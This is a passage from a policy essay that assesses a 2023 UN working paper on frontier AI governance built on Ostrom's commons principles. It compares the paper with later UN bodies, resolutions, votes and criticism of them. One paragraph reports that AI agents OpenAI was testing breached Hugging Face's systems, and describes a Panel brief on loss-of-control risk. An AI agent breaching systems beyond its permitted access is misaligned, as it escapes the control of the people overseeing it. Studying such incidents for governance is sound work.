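The two omitted parts have the most support. The omission matters most for monitoring. In step four, Hausenloy and Dennis ask for credible third-party testing but don't say whom the testers should answer to. A tester who depends on a company for access or money may not be much more independent than the company's own staff.

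The seventh principle changes most. Ostrom's version protects users from outside authority. If fishers have worked out rules for their own waters, the government should not interfere. The working paper's version is nearly the reverse, since it is about how an outside authority can get users to accept it. If the users of this commons are AI developers, Ostrom's principle would defend their right to regulate themselves, but Hausenloy and Dennis reject self-regulation as insufficient.

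There are good reasons to reject it here. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked how well Ostrom's principles apply to global resources and to the risks of emerging technologies. Local control can do harm at that scale because companies and lower-level governments can leave people elsewhere to bear the harm they cause. Stern therefore rewrote the seventh principle so that higher authorities would delegate where necessary and give lower ones the knowledge and resources to make good rules. The working paper's proposals to help national regulators and train officials fit this version well. Hausenloy and Dennis could have defended their change on these grounds, but they present the steps as Ostrom's framework and do not mention altering it.

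### Whether local lessons apply to AI

Ostrom thought that research on local commons could inform global problems. In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, McGinnis and Ostrom argued that the underlying logic is similar at both scales, so similar principles should support cooperation. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues were more cautious in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999). They wrote that some experience transfers directly, but that users find it harder to organise when a resource is large and complex, when they lack a shared understanding of how it works, and when their interests differ widely. All three conditions apply to AI.

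Frontier AI resembles a local commons in one respect, the small number of actors involved. According to Stern, local commons typically have between tens and a few thousand users, compared with millions or billions for a global resource such as the climate. Only a few companies build frontier models, so they can watch one another more easily than the world's fuel users can. But a developer's mistakes could harm people anywhere, whereas villagers who overfish their own waters go hungry themselves. Villagers can also learn from a bad season because fish stocks usually recover within a generation, but the world might not recover from a catastrophe caused by AI.

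A more basic problem is that nobody knows how much capacity a society has to absorb AI, or how much of it a new model uses, whereas a community can count its trees and divide them up. Ostrom and colleagues warn that resources that are hard to measure are hard to manage at any scale. Without a measure, the Advisory Body would have no obvious way to set a quota and would have to regulate a substitute, such as compute or dangerous capabilities. Speed is also a concern. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern observe in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that local institutions have lasted for centuries under stable conditions but often fail when change is rapid.

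Ostrom's principles also don't determine what the commons is. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same eight principles to shared resources such as data, computing power and the models themselves, and argues that the communities that build and depend on them should govern them together. One example is BigScience, a collaboration that used publicly funded supercomputers to train openly licensed language models. Garrido-Merchán sees open models as part of the commons, while Hausenloy and Dennis see the open release of frontier models as a threat to it. The principles don't resolve this disagreement, because the answer depends on how dangerous a given model is once anyone can download it.

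The first principle Stern added for global commons was to invest in science, because users cannot monitor or penalise what they do not understand. The small scientific panel on AI that Hausenloy and Dennis promise in Part II, modelled on the IPCC, would have fit naturally here, but they never design it in Part III. They mention pooling expertise and a report on the consultations, but not who would sit on the panel, how its members would review evidence or how often it would publish. This is the largest gap in the proposal, given how highly Hausenloy and Dennis rate the IPCC model.

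### Why recommend norms if only binding rules work?

Part I of the working paper says that only binding oversight can coordinate responsible progress and that existing principles and guidelines have had limited impact, but Part III recommends norms.

Hausenloy and Dennis reply that binding international rules will take years of building trust and expertise, and that the UN can prepare for them by getting governments to agree on aims and methods. Hausenloy and Dennis leave open the possibility of a framework that all 193 member states would eventually sign, with strict safety requirements and effective audits. They add that states can enforce rules in the meantime. The sanctions in step five would be binding under national law, and a company that broke the rules could lose access to several large markets at once.

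The second part of the reply works better. It removes the contradiction by giving the UN and national governments different jobs, and it doesn't require the UN to have powers it lacks. But it depends heavily on the United States and China, because the frontier developers are mostly there. Other countries could still close their markets to those developers, but they would lose access to useful products.

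The claim that norms give regulators time to catch up is less convincing, because it holds only if developers slow down while the talks go on. Hausenloy and Dennis say that companies should not develop frontier AI without restriction until governments can assess it properly. But if their own commons argument is right, no company will slow down alone.

Ostrom's research offers a solution that the paper does not use. Part I argues much as Garrett Hardin did in 1968, when he wrote that people who share a resource will inevitably ruin it unless it is privatised or controlled by the state. Ostrom's main finding was that this is often false. Ostrom and colleagues give the example of grasslands that stretch across Russia, China and Mongolia. About three-quarters of the pasture had deteriorated in the Russian section, where the state had imposed collective farms. More than a third had deteriorated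 in the Chinese section, which had been collectivised and then privatised, and a tenth in Mongolia, where herders still moved between pastures under traditional group ownership.

Talking can help even without enforcement. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reported that when participants in experiments could communicate, they overharvested less and earned more in total, contrary to game theory's predictions. Ostrom and colleagues add that cooperation can grow if not too many people start out purely selfish and participants can build reputations for being trustworthy. A few AI companies that know one another might meet those conditions.

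This evidence is too limited to rely on heavily. The gains in the experiments were small compared with the fortunes at stake in AI, and Ostrom and colleagues also say that norms are sometimes not enough, so someone has to write rules, monitor compliance and punish violations. Still, the evidence supports a modest version of the working paper's advice, in which the UN brings developers and governments together to talk and states turn the results into law. It does not support the claim that only binding oversight can work.

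### A broader plan from the same research centre

In the same month, UNU-CPR published a technical note by Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023). *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* addresses AI as a whole, not only the most capable models. It emphasises risks including surveillance, autonomous weapons, disinformation and biased systems that entrench discrimination. Some of these had already affected the UN's own work. In 2022, attackers killed people at a UN peacekeeping operation in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and observers partly blamed online disinformation.

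The paper bases its case for UN leadership on human rights, development and peace. Every member state has ratified at least one international human rights treaty, and the paper argues that these treaties already apply to AI, whether a government or a company uses it. On development, it cites an estimate that AI could help achieve 134 of the targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and hinder 51. Capacity in poorer countries is therefore central to the paper, as are working conditions there, because leading AI companies employ poorly paid people in those countries to label data.

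Fournier-Tombs and colleagues take apart the same kinds of organisation that Hausenloy and Dennis examine, but look for reusable parts. They do not insist on a new agency. Their main building blocks would work as follows:

- A framework convention, which is a binding treaty, would set out broad commitments and leave the details to later agreements or national law. It would build on the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members had already adopted.
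- Working groups would regularly revise more specific standards, for example on hardware, labour or open-source technology.
- Scientists would assess the state of AI perhaps once a year, compared with every five to seven years for the IPCC.
- Companies and civil society groups could contribute to meetings, but only states could vote, because governments answer to citizens and companies do not.

The note leaves four decisions to policymakers: how to keep rules up to date, how to involve companies and civil society, how to coordinate with regional and national rules, and which uses of AI to cover, including whether to treat military AI separately.

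The two papers disagree about what stage the UN had reached. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues think UNESCO and others had largely laid the groundwork of ethical norms, so they expect pressure for law next. They also reject the common belief that only a loose, voluntary framework can keep up with AI. A convention can stay fixed while the standards under it change. This is a good answer to the working paper's complaint that treaties are too static, but it doesn't address the doubt that states would agree to a convention at all. The note suggests that rule-making might have to move beyond consensus, but governments that worry about being outvoted would then have even less reason to join.

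A companion paper, *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture* (Ndior, 2023), supports a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitization, partly because a body covering only AI might be too specialised to adapt to new technology. Ndior, who also co-wrote the technical note, wants long-term monitoring of what participants do.

The technical note has more to offer someone wrongly refused a job or a loan by a biased system. Hausenloy and Dennis give bias half a sentence in their first step. The note, however, says very little about how anyone would control a model that its own developers do not understand. An institution could in principle work on both problems, but the UN has few experts, and the two papers would have them work on different ones.

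### The case for a smaller UN role

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, agrees with much of the working paper. He opposes a global AI agency with a broad mandate, prefers voluntary frameworks, and thinks the UN could be a useful source of information for poorer countries. He adapted the essay from a letter he wrote to the UN's technology envoy before the Advisory Body first met.

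He would limit even this role in two ways. The UN should work through its existing agencies, because weapons, surveillance and economic development raise different problems and need different institutions. It should also focus on well-understood, less divisive problems rather than try to impose new principles on the whole world. Both limits conflict with a Universal Declaration on AI that puts extreme risks first.

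Nabil cites a late 2023 vote on autonomous weapons as evidence for the second limit. The resolution was not binding and mainly stressed the need to understand and address the problem. Five countries still voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China and Israel. He argues that if states could not agree on that, they would find it much harder to agree on vaguely defined long-term risks. The vote is also evidence that the UN can adopt a norm without unanimity. But this does little to help Hausenloy and Dennis's plan, which depends on China in particular, and China abstained.

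Nabil's first limit is harder to defend for foundation models. It could lead to the "whack-a-mole" that Hausenloy and Dennis warn about in Part I, with separate agencies each dealing with one use and nobody responsible for the model itself. His approach suits a facial recognition system much better than it suits GPT-4.

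## What the UN built, compared with the paper's advice

The UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body (2023), the committee Hausenloy and Dennis were writing for, published an interim report that December. It conceded that the UN had no cure-all for governing AI, but argued that universal membership made the UN a good place to share knowledge and agree on norms, which is close to the working paper's case for moral authority. The Advisory Body's members were friendlier to open-source AI than Hausenloy and Dennis. They thought it could help spread AI's benefits across borders, though they noted that experts still disagreed about the safety of open models.

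The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed in September. Its members had held 18 expert sessions and received more than 250 written submissions. They found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them. They made seven recommendations:

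1. an independent scientific panel that reports every year;
2. a policy dialogue, twice a year, between governments, companies and civil society;
3. an exchange to compare and improve technical standards for AI;
4. a network of training centres that would also offer compute and data;
5. a global fund to help poorer countries get access to computing power and models;
6. a framework for sharing and using training data;
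7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The Advisory Body also had to consider an international AI agency, and decided not to recommend one for the time being. Nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The Body's members reviewed much the same precedents as Part II of the working paper and reached similar conclusions. The IAEA deals with weapons that are costly to build and hard to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. They also thought AI research needed a less centralised approach than CERN's.

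The Advisory Body went further than Hausenloy and Dennis in saying when governments might need an agency: if developers seemed likely to build AI that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if there were signs of superintelligence. It warned that waiting for a threat to appear could leave too little time to respond, so it wanted the scientific panel to keep watch. But it concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks, whereas the working paper's first recommendation was to focus on extreme risks.

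Member states took up the first two recommendations almost at once. They adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, and in it committed to creating both the panel and the dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

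The details took another eleven months to negotiate. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets them out and covers only civilian AI. It gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. These reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

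The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its topics include safety, human rights, human oversight, the compatibility of national rules and help for countries that lack AI capacity. It cannot make rules. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Both bodies depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the General Assembly can reconsider their terms when it reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session.

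The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States objected when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Newsday reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

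The working paper's third step starts with the United States and China. The UN instead won over most of the world, in a lopsided vote, before it had won over the United States. Two Americans and two Chinese members sit on the Panel, but they don't represent their governments.

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It warns about AI agents and misuse, and also covers health, work, the environment, human rights and children. According to UN News' *'The science is here'*, Guterres said at the launch that governments could no longer claim ignorance.

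Five days later the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The US government took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking makes the working paper's guess that poorer countries would be cautious look optimistic, although governments can want both caution and capacity.

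AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first brief on 21 September, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*. The Panel found that stopping this breach did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but the Advisory Body's first condition for considering an agency was only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, and the brief makes it harder to argue that this prospect is remote.

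### The eight recommendations in 2026

The working paper has two lists of eight recommendations. The table uses the executive summary's list, which is the only one that mentions companies' safety plans.

| Recommendation | What the UN has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of frontier AI, starting at the research stage | The Panel studies the most capable models and loss of control, but the Dialogue covers all civilian AI | Partly adopted |
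| Get countries to converge on risk assessments, model tests and hardware controls | The Dialogue discusses compatible rules, but resolution 79/325 sets no common tests or hardware controls | Partly adopted |
| Consult the world on acceptable risk, and call for a halt to dangerous research | Consultations took place, but neither new body has a mandate to call for a halt | Partly adopted |
| Engage leading companies, and submit their safety plans to international scrutiny | Companies attend the Dialogue but do not have to submit plans | Partly adopted |
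| Help countries regulate, so that AI develops at a manageable pace | Capacity-building is on the Dialogue's agenda, but the pace of development is not | Partly adopted |
| Create high-trust settings where developers and regulators share skills | The Advisory Body suggested fellowships at technology companies, but resolution 79/325 creates none | Not adopted |
| Use open forums to hold developers and regulators accountable | Accountability is a Dialogue topic, but there is no procedure for examining a company's conduct | Partly adopted |
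| Help poorer countries take part in governance and share the benefits | Each body has a co-chair from a developing country, but resolution 79/325 creates no fund | Adopted for participation only |

Where the UN did part of what the paper advised, it usually created a place to discuss the problem but left out whatever would have constrained developers. One reason is that Hausenloy and Dennis addressed their advice to the Advisory Body, a temporary committee that was free to advocate policies. That body finished its work in 2024, and neither of its successors has that freedom.

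The UN panel's members chose to focus on frontier models. Resolution 79/325 mentions neither frontier AI nor foundation models, but the panel's preliminary report names foundation and general-purpose models as its main topic. A later panel could choose a different focus under the same mandate. This panel also plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, according to Tanner and colleagues.

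The UN promoted open models, whereas the paper's advice was to halt the open release of frontier models. The Advisory Body called for shared resources that include open models, and suggested that its proposed fund could support a repository of them. Resolution 79/325 makes the development of open models a topic for the Dialogue. Neither text distinguishes clearly between frontier models and weaker ones, so a government could support both open models in general and limits on the most dangerous. Still, it would be hard to persuade the Assembly to support a halt, because most of its members cannot build such models themselves.

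Resolution 79/325 also contains no UN sanctions guidelines or model laws. National governments have not moved steadily towards the strict penalties that the paper advised the UN to encourage. According to Tanner and colleagues, the European Union postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In June 2026 the United States, acting alone, used an export-control order to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises that order as a matter of executive discretion with no legal process behind it. Such an order is almost the opposite of the aligned penalties under agreed rules that the 2023 paper envisaged.

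Scrutiny of companies' safety plans has also stayed mostly national. Tanner and colleagues report that US government evaluators have agreements to test models from five leading companies before release. A separate US order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. An international version was still only a proposal from outside the UN in January 2026, when the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The Center expected that delivering this and the document's other proposals would take two Dialogues.

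The Summit of the Future did not produce the Universal Declaration on AI. The closest equivalents are the Compact and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, on trustworthy AI for development and on capacity-building. None of them settles how much risk is acceptable or how fast development should go. The "common understandings" planned for 2027 could come closer to the declaration, but three years later than the paper's timetable.

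The proposal that fared best, a scaled-down IPCC, is on neither list. Hausenloy and Dennis promised it in Part II, and the Scientific Panel is recognisably that body. It is not clear whether the Panel costs close to the $6 million a year they suggested. Its named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's report does not give the amounts.

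### How slow the UN was

The Panel's first report came out 34 months after the working paper and 21 months after the Compact. At the growth rates the Panel gives, the length of software tasks AI agents can complete would have grown roughly 8- to 38-fold in those 21 months, which supports the paper's warning about slow UN processes.

But the delay was mostly political. Governments spent 11 of the 21 months negotiating the Panel's terms and another five and a half choosing its members. The scientists then wrote their report in about four and a half months. They also assessed the Hugging Face breach fairly quickly. Participants in the policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe were discussing it on 23 July, and the Panel published its brief about two months later. The slowness seems to come mainly from having to get 193 governments to agree, which the Panel no longer has to do for each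 publication. Hausenloy and Dennis treated it more broadly, as a general feature of the UN.

That advantage could be temporary, and the report was preliminary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, and its current members' terms end in February 2029. Setting norms will also take negotiation, which was slow the first time.

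### Resemblance and influence

The UN did several things that Hausenloy and Dennis recommended, but not necessarily because of their paper. The official account does not mention the paper. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel the direct product of the Advisory Body's recommendation, so any influence the paper had would probably have come through the Advisory Body.

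Fournier-Tombs, whom Hausenloy and Dennis thank for her input, became the Advisory Body's research lead. According to the United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*, she coordinated research support on risks, opportunities and governance solutions for the body's 38 experts. Bengio, whom Hausenloy and Dennis also thank, now co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. These links make it plausible that people inside the process knew the paper, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mind. Bengio held his views on AI risk independently of it.

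No UN document is known to cite the working paper, although the long reference lists in the UN's reports could include it. Resolution 79/325 does not cite it, but that means little because the resolution cites only other resolutions.

The paper's main ideas were also common in 2023. Ho and colleagues had proposed a scientific commission two months earlier. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance had analysed the submissions that the Compact process received by the end of January 2023, then made foundation models the subject of its own. If a UNU-CPR publication influenced the Panel's design, it was more likely the technical note that Fournier-Tombs co-wrote. The note suggested that scientists might assess AI once a year, as the Panel now does, while Hausenloy and Dennis gave no schedule. But an annual report is an obvious choice for a fast-moving subject, so this is also weak evidence.

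### The dispute over the result

Supporters value the new bodies mainly for including everyone. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, call the resolution a timely and substantive step at a time when governments rarely agree. Tanner and colleagues describe a dialogue in which some participants saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. Because 118 countries had been outside all seven earlier initiatives, inclusion is an achievement even though it has not produced a rule. Its practical value depends on whether those countries can use their seats to influence developers elsewhere.

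Critics have focused on the Panel's independence. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel has not published its members' interests, the conditions attached to donations or its method for resolving disagreements. They also find it inconsistent that the Panel criticises companies for testing their own products but relies heavily on evidence from those companies. Hausenloy and Dennis had predicted a shortage of data from companies, which is part of this problem.

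Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of the idea. According to the preliminary report, the Panel had full discretion over its content, which partly answers their worry about interference by governments. Their worry about money is harder to dismiss. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose their interests but doesn't require the UN to publish them. Publishing them would be an easy remedy, and other scientific bodies already do it. The European Medicines Agency, for example, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

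Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel puts so much weight on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. Hausenloy and Dennis would count the same emphasis as a success. The Panel could defend its choice more easily if it explained how it ranks its topics.

There is also disagreement about whether the Panel should recommend policies. Its co-chairs declined to do so in July, saying that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The United Nations University (2025) had similarly advised that such scientific bodies should avoid prescribing policy while keeping their findings useful for decisions. The Manushya Foundation (2026), a campaign group, replies that governments already have enough evidence but lack political will. It wanted the Panel to name the business model of large technology companies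 as its central finding.

The co-chairs have the better case for now, because the United States already considers the Panel an overreach and a list of demands would strengthen that charge. But their restraint means the Panel won't press companies and governments to slow down, which the working paper's plan relied on a UN body to do. The Secretary-General can still press them, and Guterres has urged governments not to wait, but he has no mandate from member states to set limits on AI development.

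### Rival venues

Governments are also building their own forums. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and some thought the organization was mostly for show. The United States has Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

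Hausenloy and Dennis wanted small partnerships to try out rules that the UN could later spread. They also warned that states might choose whichever forum suited them, which so far is a better description of these two groups. Neither group is obviously testing rules for frontier models, and each has one of the two leading AI powers at its centre and the other outside.

Britain's proposal is closer to the paper's advice. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it could bring together the two governments with the most leverage, but it would again leave out most of the 118 countries that the UN set out to include.
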